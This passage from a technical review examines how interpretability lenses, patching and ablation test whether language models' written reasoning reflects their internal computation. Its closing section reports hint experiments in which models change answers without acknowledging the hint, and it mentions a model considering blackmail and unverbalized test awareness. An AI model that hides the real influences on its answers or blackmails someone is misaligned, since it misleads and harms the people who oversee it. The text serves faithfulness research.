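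The analyst then has to change the text that follows. Deleting it, as Li and colleagues did by cutting solutions short, shows at most that the model could answer without it. A stronger test replaces all the remaining reasoning with a consistent argument for a different answer, without stating that answer. If the model still gives its early answer, it may have ignored the argument or read and rejected it. Imposing attention weights from an ordinary run, as Kang and colleagues did, helps to separate these cases. Patching all the reasoning tokens together, at every layer from the lowest up, would show whether any influence remains.

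The same edits also need to change answers on questions where the reasoning text clearly matters. Bürger and colleagues' criterion is a reasonable way to pick these questions: the model must have less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning. If the edits change few answers on these questions too, they are too weak to show anything about the easy ones.

The number of trials limits the strength of the conclusion. If $n$ independent edits change no answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. Sixty edits with no changed answers are compatible with a rate of 5%, and it takes about 300 to lower the limit to 1%.

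None of the studies described here applies this whole combination to the same questions. A study that did could show that the reasoning went unused only for the questions and model it tested, and only for the text after the chosen point. To show that the reasoning was also unfaithful, the analyst would need evidence that the model reached the answer in a different way from the one it wrote down.

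## Following silent intermediate results through the layers

An early answer reveals little about how the model reached it. If an analyst can read "49" before a model has written anything about (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model may have calculated the answer, recalled it or made a good guess. Also finding "21" along the way is evidence that the model added 4 and 17, because it would not have needed 21 to recall or guess 49.

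Intermediate results can also show that a correct written solution misdescribes the model's calculation. The usual solution goes through 21, 42 and 49. The network might instead multiply out the bracket, getting 8 and 34, and add those to reach 42. Both routes give the same answer, so only the steps distinguish them. If the layers showed 8 and 34 but never 21, that would be evidence that the model didn't use the method it wrote down.

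The order of the steps provides a further check. Within a single forward pass, a silent step that depends on an earlier one has to happen at a deeper layer. The silent order matches the written order if each result appears at a deeper layer than the result before it in the text.

### Three values in one calculation

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49 without writing any steps. They read the vectors at the last token with the Jacobian lens, which shows the words that a vector inclines the model to write. Neither the intermediate results, 21 and 42, nor the answer ranked highly in the first third of the network. All three then rose together until about 71% of the way through, where their ranks diverged. The value 21 reached the top rank first, 42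 reached it about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

The late appearance of 49 is weak evidence that the model computed the numbers in sequence, because in the final layers the lens shows whatever token the model is about to write. The appearance of 21 before 42 is more informative. The gap between them is small, since 8% of the depth covers only about two of the 25 evenly spaced layers that Gurnee and colleagues sampled, but they also report that patching identified the same depths as important to the calculation. The earlier joint rise in the numbers' ranks may mean only that the network had detected an arithmetic problem, which would raise the ranks of many numbers.

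The network may have calculated 21 at a different depth from the one where it appears. The model had read "4 + 17" several tokens before the equals sign, so it could have done the addition there and fetched the result later through attention. A reading at the last token can't show whether the model calculated 21 there or fetched it.

Silent steps can also occur while the model is writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers, "nine" in higher ones, "seven" above those, and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. The network had gone through both steps of the calculation at a single token without writing any of it in the text.

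### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses an intermediate result by replacing it with another. Their simplest example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the intermediate layers.

The lens gives each word a direction at each layer. Let $v_s$ be the direction for "spider" and $v_a$ the direction for "ant", and put them side by side in a matrix $V$. The procedure first finds how much of each direction the vector $h$ contains:

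$$c = V^{+}h$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the combination of the two directions that comes closest to $h$. It takes into account that the directions may overlap. The procedure then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If $h$ contains 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", the new vector is $h - 0.8\,v_s + 0.8\,v_a$. Gurnee and colleagues made this change at every token over a range of layers and let the model continue. Its answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

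They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. A swap counted as successful if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, a rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 81%, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

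A swap could succeed even if the network never looks up the number of legs. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so replacing it with "ant" would also bring in some "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly, at different ranges of layers. If swapping the concept worked only by bringing in the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that the network used the animal to find the number.

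A second check tested how much of the working representation the lens captures. For 90 two-step questions, the team represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's vectors over other prompts that implied the same concept. They then split this average into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when they also held the lens directions for the concept at their original values. The part of the vector that the lens can translate into words therefore had most of the effect on these answers.

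A swap can fail even when the model performed the step, because the lens has directions only for single tokens and many concepts need several. For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the lens could show only the fragment "phot". In another test, swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping directions built for the whole names changed it from Russian to German.

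The lens evidence is weaker for numbers. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts named in the prompt, such as France in a question about its capital. Swaps between countries redirected the answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words succeeded in none of 48 at normal strength. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small integers in a form that the lens directions for number words don't match. If so, the 21 and 42 that the lens shows in the Opus example may accompany the calculation without being the values the network uses in it. The patching result matters more for that example, because patching doesn't depend on the lens having the right directions.

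### From silent steps to written ones

None of these prompts included a request for written reasoning. If Opus 4.5 had written out the usual solution, its steps would have matched the silent ones in content and order, but the match would be between two different runs. Kudo and colleagues found that a model did less of the calculation in advance when it was going to write out every step, so finding silent steps in a run with a direct answer doesn't establish that they also occur silently when the model writes a solution. To test that, an analyst would have to look for 21 and 42 at the end of the prompt in a run where the model goes on to write them.

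Another result from Gurnee and colleagues suggests that writing out steps replaces some of the silent computation. At each token, they ablated the ten strongest lens directions over a band of layers. Ablating the widest band cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. On GSM8K's word problems, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The team interprets this to mean that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

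The design of the ablation exaggerates this difference. To avoid blocking the model's normal output, Gurnee and colleagues spared its ten most likely next tokens. The ablation would therefore remove the direction for 21 from a model using that number silently, but not from one about to write it. The comparison still supports the idea that written numbers can replace silent ones.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) applied the Jacobian lens directly to written reasoning. At each layer, they took the vectors at the ends of sentences and clauses and averaged them within successive phases of each text. They then compared pairs of texts on the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, to find the words whose lens directions pointed most towards the faithful text at each layer and phase. A simple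 classifier predicted the label of a new text from how strongly its vectors aligned with those words' directions and how that alignment changed across layers and phases.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, averaged 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model across five datasets. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best alternative method scored 0.655 for the Qwen3 model and 0.644 for the Llama model. The internal vectors evidently contain information about the labels that the alternatives did not capture. The alternatives included a language model that judged the text, but not a text classifier trained on the same labels, so some of the advantage may come from differences in wording that the vectors also reflect.

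Wang and colleagues sort the words the classifier relies on into groups for context, explanation, checking and reporting. These groups describe the kind of thing the model is doing. They could help to detect a text that drifts away from the question, but they would not show whether the network calculated 21 when it wrote 21. The classifier also takes its features only from the internal vectors, without comparing individual steps or checking the features against the content of each sentence.

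### Carries in written addition

Dalton's addition study comes closer to a step-by-step comparison. Besides the probing and patching experiments on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct described earlier, it includes Jacobian-lens readings from three successive training stages of the model, taken as it processes a written addition. In a line such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10", Dalton read the vectors at the plus sign, just before the carry, and at the equals sign, just before the result. The readings cover layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32.

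Dalton used a lens fitted to the base model, from before these training stages, and tried two ways of turning its output into words. One used each version's own final normalisation and unembedding, and the other used the base model's for all of them. The table gives the median rank of the correct next token at layer 23, where 1 is best:

| Training stage | Carry, own unembedding | Carry, base unembedding | Result, own unembedding | Result, base unembedding |
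|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Latest | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the base model's unembedding, the carry was usually at or near the top of the list before it appeared in the text, but the same vectors seemed to contain almost no trace of it when decoded with the latest version's own unembedding. Dalton reasonably prefers the base model's unembedding for comparing versions because it matches the lens, but fitting a new lens to each version would be better.

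The sample consists of 30 lines from 23 problems. Dalton chose the lines because blocking attention to them had a large effect on what the models predicted next. The sample can show that a carry is sometimes legible just before it appears in the text, but not how often this happens in ordinary solutions. It also does not show that the network worked out the carry silently, because the text had usually stated the carry a line earlier and the network could have copied it.

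In one example, "8 + 1 (carry) = 9", the top readings before the 1 were forms of the word "carry", and 1 itself ranked only 82nd. Dalton takes this to mean that the vector reflected the coming number's role before its exact value. But the lens also counts effects on later tokens, so it may instead have picked up the word "carry" that comes just after the 1.

The other example may show a real silent step. Just before the result of "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens gave 14 a higher probability than 15 in all three versions and in the base model. The text never mentions 14, the sum before adding the carry. If 15 overtook 14 at a later layer, the network would have done the two additions in the order the text lists the numbers. But Dalton reports no results for layers after 23, and the models were reading a supplied solution, so we can't tell from the text whether each model would have written 15 itself.

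Dalton also tested whether the models need the written carry, by blocking attention to it while they continued a solution. Blocking only the line that applied the carry changed the relevant digit little more often than blocking a random line. Blocking the preceding line as well, where the text had usually worked out the carry, did much more damage:

| Training stage | Correct with nothing blocked | Two carry lines blocked | Two random lines blocked |
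|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Middle | 78.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Latest | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 28, although the paper gives the sample as 51. If the sample was 28, the difference between blocking carry lines and blocking random lines would be seven problems for the latest version. Blocking the carry lines also changed other digits, so not all of the damage came from losing the carry. Still, the result suggests that the models often could not replace the written carry with a silent one. Probes on the final token of the prompt had predicted incoming carries with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. That information was apparently not enough for the models to continue correctly when the carry lines were blocked.

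### Filler characters in place of steps

Some models produce visible text that cannot contain their reasoning. They are useful controls because any intermediate results a lens finds in them must come from somewhere other than that text. The control works only if the model actually computes intermediate results, which is harder to establish.

In an early example, *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a small transformer (4 layers, 34 million parameters) to decide whether any three items in a list summed to zero. Each item had three digits, and the sums ignored multiples of ten. Half of the training examples included worked steps before the answer, and the rest had a row of dots there as filler.

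When the model wrote dots, the logit lens showed mostly numbers from the problem and its worked steps at layers 1 and 2. Dots began to appear among the top-ranked tokens at layer 3 and dominated at layer 4, where tokens from the worked steps often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model reasons in the early layers and then overwrites the reasoning with filler. When he had the model write its highest-ranked token other than a dot, it produced worked steps without losing accuracy.

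Because the model was trained on two formats for the same problems, a simpler explanation is that its second choice after a dot may just be what it would have written in the other format. Writing out those second choices doesn't recover a hidden calculation either, because each number goes back into the model as input and the rest of the run becomes ordinary written reasoning. Some of the numbers at layers 1 and 2 may also be copies of the input.

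The recovered steps may also describe a method the model did not use. In the worked steps, later calculations depend on earlier results, and Bharadwaj notes that this kind of dependence is incompatible with the parallel computation that filler tokens allow. The model may instead have solved the problem by checking many combinations at once. To help settle this, researchers could remove the second-ranked token's direction while the model writes dots and check whether its answer changes.

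### A network that repeats its layers

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, can extend its computation without writing anything. It has two initial layers, a group of four that it repeats, and two final layers. With 16 repetitions, each token goes through 68 layers of processing. Each repetition can use results from the previous one, so the model could in principle carry out a chain of steps silently.

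Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for a latent chain of thought in problems like 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They told the model to answer immediately. It got only 19% of 2,000 problems right, and they kept 67 correct cases in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should have become prominent before the answer did.

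There was no clear sequence at any of the four repeated layers. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few repetitions, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. In most cases the two swapped ranks around the sixth repetition, which Lu and colleagues suggest might mean the model was re-evaluating its answer.

The readings depended heavily on which of those layers Lu and colleagues decoded and which method they used. At the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens, which passes the same vector through the model's own two final layers, gave digits. At the first repeated layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". To track the two results, they therefore used the logit lens at the third layer and the coda lens at the fourth.

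They compared both numbers with the word "the", which is a poor baseline because any digit should outrank it when the model is predicting a number. An unrelated digit would have been a better comparison. Averaging over 67 problems could also hide a sequence that occurred at different repetitions in different problems.

Huginn may do little multi-step reasoning in silence. On GSM8K, it never solved more than 4.93% of the problems without written steps, even with 256 repetitions. With written steps, it solved 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under lenient scoring. Not finding the sequence in Huginn is therefore weak evidence about whether a lens would find one in a model that is good at silent reasoning.

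### Reasoning in vectors

CODI trains a model to reason in vectors instead of words. Rather than writing a token and reading it back, as an ordinary model would, a CODI model passes the vector from its last layer back to its first. The public version built on Llama 3.2 1B does this six times before it answers.

In an informal test, the logit lens recovered plausible steps from this model on a problem about a team of 3 that recruits 5 new members, after which each member recruits 2 more people. The lens showed 8, the size of the team after the first round, and 16, the number of people who join in the second. Both intermediate results are correct, and the model had written neither. The lens's readings remained spread over many tokens until the last few layers, so this test is weaker evidence of steps at intermediate depths than the Opus example.

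The lens never showed the final answer, but it is unclear what that answer was. The test uses 10 as the answer, while the correct total is 24. If the model answered 10, the lens showed two correct steps before the model got the total wrong. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text did show 10 at the first, third and fifth vectors.

That reading changed with the data used to train the lens. A lens trained on only the first, third and fifth of CODI's vectors showed 10, but one trained on only the third and fifth did not. A lens trained on the second, fourth and sixth gave more words and line breaks. The model was the same in every case, so the 10 may come more from the lens than from the model.

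## How readings of intermediate layers mislead

A lens can make later written steps look unnecessary by showing an answer that the network has not settled on, or make written steps look indispensable by missing computation that the network did not write out. Most documented cases come from short prompts rather than long chains of thought, but studies of written reasoning use the same lenses.

### Words the model isn't using

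In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that a word could be read from the model's intermediate layers even when the model wasn't using it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text never named. Some prompts asked for the language itself or for something that depended on it, such as a famous author who wrote in it. Others asked the model to continue the passage or say whether it switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" in every case.

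The researchers then swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens. The model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across all eight passages. An analyst could not have determined from the readings alone which answers depended on the word.

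The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage itself. The result shows that the model did not use "Spanish" at those tokens, but it does not show that the model continued the passage without using any readable word.

A word read from an intermediate layer is not necessarily an early version of the model's answer, because it can also help the model give a different one. In another test, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a country that the sentence was not describing. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the direction for "France" at 38% to 54% of the network's depth, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. The same ablation hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. In the first task,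 the model was apparently using "France" to avoid giving it as the answer.

Within one calculation, the lens can show both numbers that the model uses and numbers that it doesn't. For the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed "seventeen" in Sonnet 4.5, but replacing the directions for 17 or 4 had essentially no effect on the answer. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top prediction, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. The model was therefore using 21 and 42, which the lens also showed, as different steps of the calculation. It seems to have done the first addition in a form that the lens didn't capture.

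The basic check is to change the word at the layers and tokens where the analyst read it and see whether the answer changes to match. If an early "30" passes this test, it is at least part of the computation. If it fails, the reading gives no reason to think the written steps were unnecessary.

### Candidates that lose their lead

A word can also lead at a middle layer without becoming the model's final prediction. In a preliminary workshop for *PatchLens*, a browser tool for examining language models, 13 philosophy graduate students applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

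"Steward" may have ranked highly in those layers only because of its association with aircraft and with the pattern of the list, without ever being close to becoming the answer. Its rank therefore doesn't show that the model first thought of "steward" and then suppressed it. Patching the vector from one of those layers into another prompt would help to show whether that vector could make the model write "steward". The student also doubted that a single prompt could support conclusions about the model in general.

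In a study of written reasoning, a candidate answer that ranks first only at intermediate layers would make the model seem to have settled on it early and then switched. Analysts can guard against this by recording the other top candidates at every layer, as well as the eventual answer. They should also repeat the reading on reworded prompts, since a candidate that ranks first under only one wording is unlikely to be a settled choice.

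### Words that would rank high anyway

The logit lens favours certain tokens at most layers, whatever the question. Belrose and colleagues argue that this makes it wrong to treat its successive readings as a belief being updated. If a reasoner's beliefs always moved in the same direction, the reasoner could have anticipated the change and made it at the start. A predictable rise in the score for "A" is therefore a poor sign that the network is gathering evidence for A.

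One remedy is to compare each reading with the token's average at the same layer over similar prompts:

$$s_\ell(v) = \log_2\frac{q_\ell(v \mid \text{this prompt})}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

Suppose the lens gives "A" a probability of 0.40 and "B" 0.30, but its averages over other questions are 0.45 for "A" and 0.15 for "B". Relative to its average, "A" scores −0.17 bits and "B" scores +1 bit. Although "A" ranks first, this question has moved the reading towards "B". The options in the comparison prompts should be shuffled, so that "A" doesn't get a higher average because it is the correct answer more often.

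Recently mentioned words are harder to account for. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on a target, such as citrus fruit or a calculation. The target often became the lens's top word during the copying, but it did so nearly as often when the prompt mentioned the target without telling the model to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the target also made little difference, but calling it irrelevant to the task reduced its presence.

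An intermediate layer may show an answer only because the text has mentioned it. This is a serious problem for multiple-choice questions, which list every option before the model starts to reason. It also affects readings taken during the reasoning, because a number the model wrote for another purpose may still be readable in the layer. Researchers should therefore compare the eventual answer with a wrong one that the text has mentioned as often and as recently.

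The lens can show words related to the topic that the text has not mentioned. After reading only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, Sonnet 4.5 had "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" among its lens words. Nearly all 80 words in such a list had reached the top 25 at some layer within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the model had to count the 40 characters in a line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty", so an analyst looking for the wrong count of 41 would also have found it.

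Searching many layers and tokens makes such false finds more likely. Suppose an unrelated number has a 0.1% chance of entering the top 25 at any one layer and token. A search over 14 layers and 50 tokens covers 700 combinations, so if they were independent, the chance of at least one appearance would be

$$1 - 0.999^{700} \approx 0.50$$

Neighbouring readings are not independent, so the true figure would differ. Running the same search for numbers unrelated to the problem gives a direct estimate of how often the search succeeds by chance.

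### Work that leaves no word

Gurnee and colleagues also found the reverse of the Spanish case, in which a quantity guided the model's behaviour without showing up in the lens. They asked the model to continue 11 passages divided into lines of a fixed width. To break lines in the right place, it had to keep track of how many characters a line could hold. It placed the breaks well, but the lens showed essentially no numbers. When they swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties at every token, the line breaks did not move.

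When asked how long the lines were in one of these passages, the model answered 46, and numbers now appeared in the lens at 20 tokens of the prompt. The same swap changed the answer to 65, close to the expected 66. When asked for the number's first letter, the model answered "F", which the swap changed to "S". Evidently the model could make the count readable in the lens when a question required it, but could use the count to break lines without doing so.

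The results for grammar were similar. A past-tense sentence shifted the reading of a tense probe by about six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the part of the probe's direction that was readable through the lens. Yet the word "past" still ranked low in the lens's output. An analyst relying on the lens would have missed the tense, even though the network represented it clearly.

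The lens can't read much of each vector. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated the vectors by combining at most a few dozen token directions, those directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond the share explained by random directions. But variance is a poor measure of importance, as the swaps on two-step questions showed. The readable part can matter a great deal for what the model reports, even though most of the network's other work happens outside it.

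A model may answer multiple-choice questions partly through computation that the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues' ablation cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly changed the model's score on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. The ablation spared the likely next words, so the result doesn't show that the model could choose a letter without any readable trace of that letter. But it does suggest that the model could reach its choice without the other words the lens would have shown. On such questions, finding no readable intermediate steps is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped them.

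The Jacobian lens extrapolates from very small changes, so it can also miss a vector that affects the output only when some quantity passes a threshold. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* analyses the error that such nonlinear effects cause when a fixed linear map replaces the later layers. Patching a whole vector avoids this problem because it makes the full change.

A result can also disappear from the readings after the network has computed it. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens's top 25 at any one comma included only about six of the words read so far, even when the readings from all the middle layers were combined. At a single layer, it included one or two. The model could still retrieve the earlier words through attention. So if "21" is legible at the end of a question but not ten tokens later, the network may still have access to it.

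When a method doesn't find an intermediate result, the analyst can't interpret that without knowing how often the method finds results that are certainly there, such as the known middle step of a two-step question. A method that reliably finds those may still miss results in other tasks. The character count, for example, was detectable when the model had to report it but not when it only had to break a line.

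### Answers that are not one token

When an answer takes several tokens, a lens may show only a fragment of it. In a scenario where a model considered blackmailing someone, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext" (presumably the start of "extort"). Someone who didn't know the scenario could easily take "black" for a colour. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on 126 questions whose unspoken intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. It worked well for single-token concepts but much less well for longer ones, and averaging the scores of all the concept's tokens did not help.

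Their template lens, which has a direction for each whole word, performed about equally well at every length. But a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top of its list, and it predicted the next word less reliably than the Jacobian lens near the output.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may underestimate internal commitment to answers spread over several tokens. It can also overestimate it. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, a high probability for "3" fits 30 as well as 36 or 3,000. The analyst can supply the "3" and read the distribution for the next digit, but then the analyst, not the model, has chosen the first digit. It is simpler to choose questions whose possible answers are single tokens that don't overlap.

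The middle layers may also represent the answer in a different language from the text. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"), but the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"), so the English words were part of the computation that produced the answer. Researchers who tracked only the Chinese character could conclude that the answer first appeared at a later layer than it did, or that the model had skipped a step.

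Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the answer reduces this problem:

$$q_\ell(\text{answer}) = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{answer}}} q_\ell(v)$$

The set $V_{\text{answer}}$ would contain "big", "bigger" and 大 here. The analyst has to choose this set before looking at the readings, because an analyst who adds whatever turns up will always find the answer. The set for a rival answer should be about the same size.

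### Readings in the wrong place

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives useful readings from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Its words are mostly noise below that band and mostly the next token above it. Gurnee and colleagues set these limits using several statistics, including how concentrated the readings are on a few words and how long a word stays top-ranked as the text continues. They note that the boundaries are more gradual in some models.

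Noise in the early layers does not prove that those layers contain nothing meaningful, since the lens itself may fail there. An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that something does change near the lower boundary. The researchers replaced the input vector for a country's name with a blend of the vectors for two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are a layer's vectors for the two unblended names, the position of the blended vector $h$ between them is

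$$p = \frac{(h-h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\|h_1-h_0\|^2}$$

In early layers, $p$ rose smoothly with the proportion of the second country. From about 38% of the depth onwards, $p$ stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them, as if the network had settled on one country. This is good evidence that the boundary reflects the model as well as the lens, at least for this kind of input.

The upper boundary matters more for the timing of answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues found that over 80% of the rise in the correct answer's probability usually came in the final 13% of the layers, or about four of 32. If Llama's last layers resemble Sonnet's, most of that rise reflects the token the model is about to write. A study that combines all the layers would then mix answers the model is holding for later use with answers it is about to write.

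Other studies have used the band on new models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, applies the 38% to 92% range to the 63 layers of its own lens. The range doesn't depend on the study's labels, so it can't have been chosen to produce a good result. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, fixes its readings at about two-thirds of the depth and also reports how performance varies across all layers. This second approach is safer because a range taken from Sonnet may not suit every model.

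Reading the lens at only one token can also miss an answer that appears at another. Gurnee and colleagues combined two of their copying tasks, so that the model had to think about citrus fruit and work out 3² − 2 while copying text. In one example, the fruit appeared in the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", and the result of the calculation appeared at the next word, "on". When one of the two was in the top ten, the other was too in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. Someone who read only "ook" would have concluded that the model was ignoring the calculation.

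### Thresholds and the scale of the scores

Even at the right layer and token, a threshold on probability can fail because of how a model scales its scores. Some models use soft-capping, which compresses large scores:

$$s' = c\,\tanh(s/c)$$

where $c$ is the cap. Suppose the answer scores 60 and each of 100 rivals scores 40. Without a cap, the answer's probability is almost 1. With a cap of 30, the scores become about 28.9 and 26.1, and the answer's probability falls to 0.14. It still ranks first, but it no longer passes a threshold of 0.3. An analyst who leaves the cap out of the lens, or applies it where the model does not, could get the opposite verdict from the same vector.

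In Gemma 3 27B, every mismatch between the text and the reading fell into one category, which Li and colleagues attribute to soft-capping. But the smaller Gemma 3 12B showed a normal spread of categories at the same threshold. Their explanation works only if the two models process their scores differently, so it needs checking against the models' settings.

The 12-billion-parameter model raises another doubt. Its agreement between reading and text on the graph problems of ProsQA was 0.926, while the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.181 and none of the other eight models exceeded 0.365. A gap this large between two models of the same family more likely comes from how they were measured than from differences in how faithfully they reason, though Li and colleagues describe the 12-billion-parameter results as confirming their main pattern. Reporting ranks alongside probabilities would help,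 because soft-capping doesn't change the order of the scores.

### When later layers make up for an ablation

Interventions are the main safeguard against these errors, but an ablation can mislead too. If an analyst removes a word from one layer and the answer stays the same, the network may not have been using the word, or later layers may have compensated for its removal.

Suppose an attention head at layer 20 normally adds 2 to the score for "eight". When the analyst ablates it, a head at layer 30 adds 1.5 more than usual. If $c$ is the contribution removed and $r$ is the extra supplied by later layers, the measured drop is

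$$c - r = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5$$

The ablation makes the first head look a quarter as important as it was in the normal run, and full compensation would make the head look useless.

Gurnee and colleagues found that later layers can rebuild a readable word from the rest of the vector, though they did not measure exactly this kind of compensation. In one test, the model named an item it was thinking of, and the researchers swapped in another concept but changed only the part of the vector that the lens could not read. The new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 5% of trials, and in none when they also held the readable part at its original value in every layer. In the few successful trials, then, later layers had apparently derived the new concept's readable form from the unreadable part. A network could restore "spider" in the same way after an analyst removed it at a single layer,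 because the clues that led to "spider" would still be there.

In another of their experiments, they switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that most strongly pass readable words from one token to another. At the worst-affected layers, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. Yet the model's top prediction for the next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Perhaps most of the lost words didn't affect the next token, or perhaps other parts of the network supplied what was missing. The change in output alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

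To check whether later layers have repaired an ablation, the analyst can read those layers again and see whether the removed word has returned. The analyst can then hold the later layers' contributions at their values from the normal run to measure how much effect the removed part had before any repair. Removing the word at every layer from the ablation onward is simpler but disturbs the network more.

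An ablation can also exaggerate a word's importance. Belrose and colleagues note that a few dimensions of the residual stream often vary far more than the rest, and that removing one can badly damage a model. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4. A direction that overlaps with one of them could seem essential to a particular answer only because removing it would harm almost any output. Researchers should therefore compare the ablation's effect on the answer with its effect on unrelated questions and with the effect of an equally large change in another direction.

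### Checks for a sound study

A study that uses intermediate layers to judge written reasoning should report:

- the layers and tokens it chose before seeing the results, along with the results at all the others;
- every string that counts as the answer, including fragments and translations;
- the same readings for wrong answers of similar frequency and meaning that the text mentions as often;
- ranks as well as probabilities, and whether the lens scales its scores as the model does;
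- how often the method finds intermediate results that the model is known to compute;
- whether changing the word where it was read changes the answer to match, and what an equally large change in another direction does;
- for any ablation with little effect, whether the word returned in later layers.

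## Detecting reasoning that leaves out what influenced the answer

A written solution can develop in step with the network's internal computation and still mislead readers by omitting something that determined the answer. Comparing their timing can't detect the omission, because the omitted influence may shape the text and the internal answer at the same time. Researchers who study such omissions usually introduce an influence themselves, so that they know what the text should mention.

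### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges this. Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint. One said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another named the option in XML metadata. The third used black squares to mark the correct options in some worked examples and the hinted option in the question. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the reasoning left out the hint in about 80% or more of the switches. When the hint was metadata or black squares, the reasoning almost always left it out.

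Reasoning models mention hints more often, but the rate varies widely between models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with the same six types of hint, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. However, final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so they leave out most of it whatever its content.

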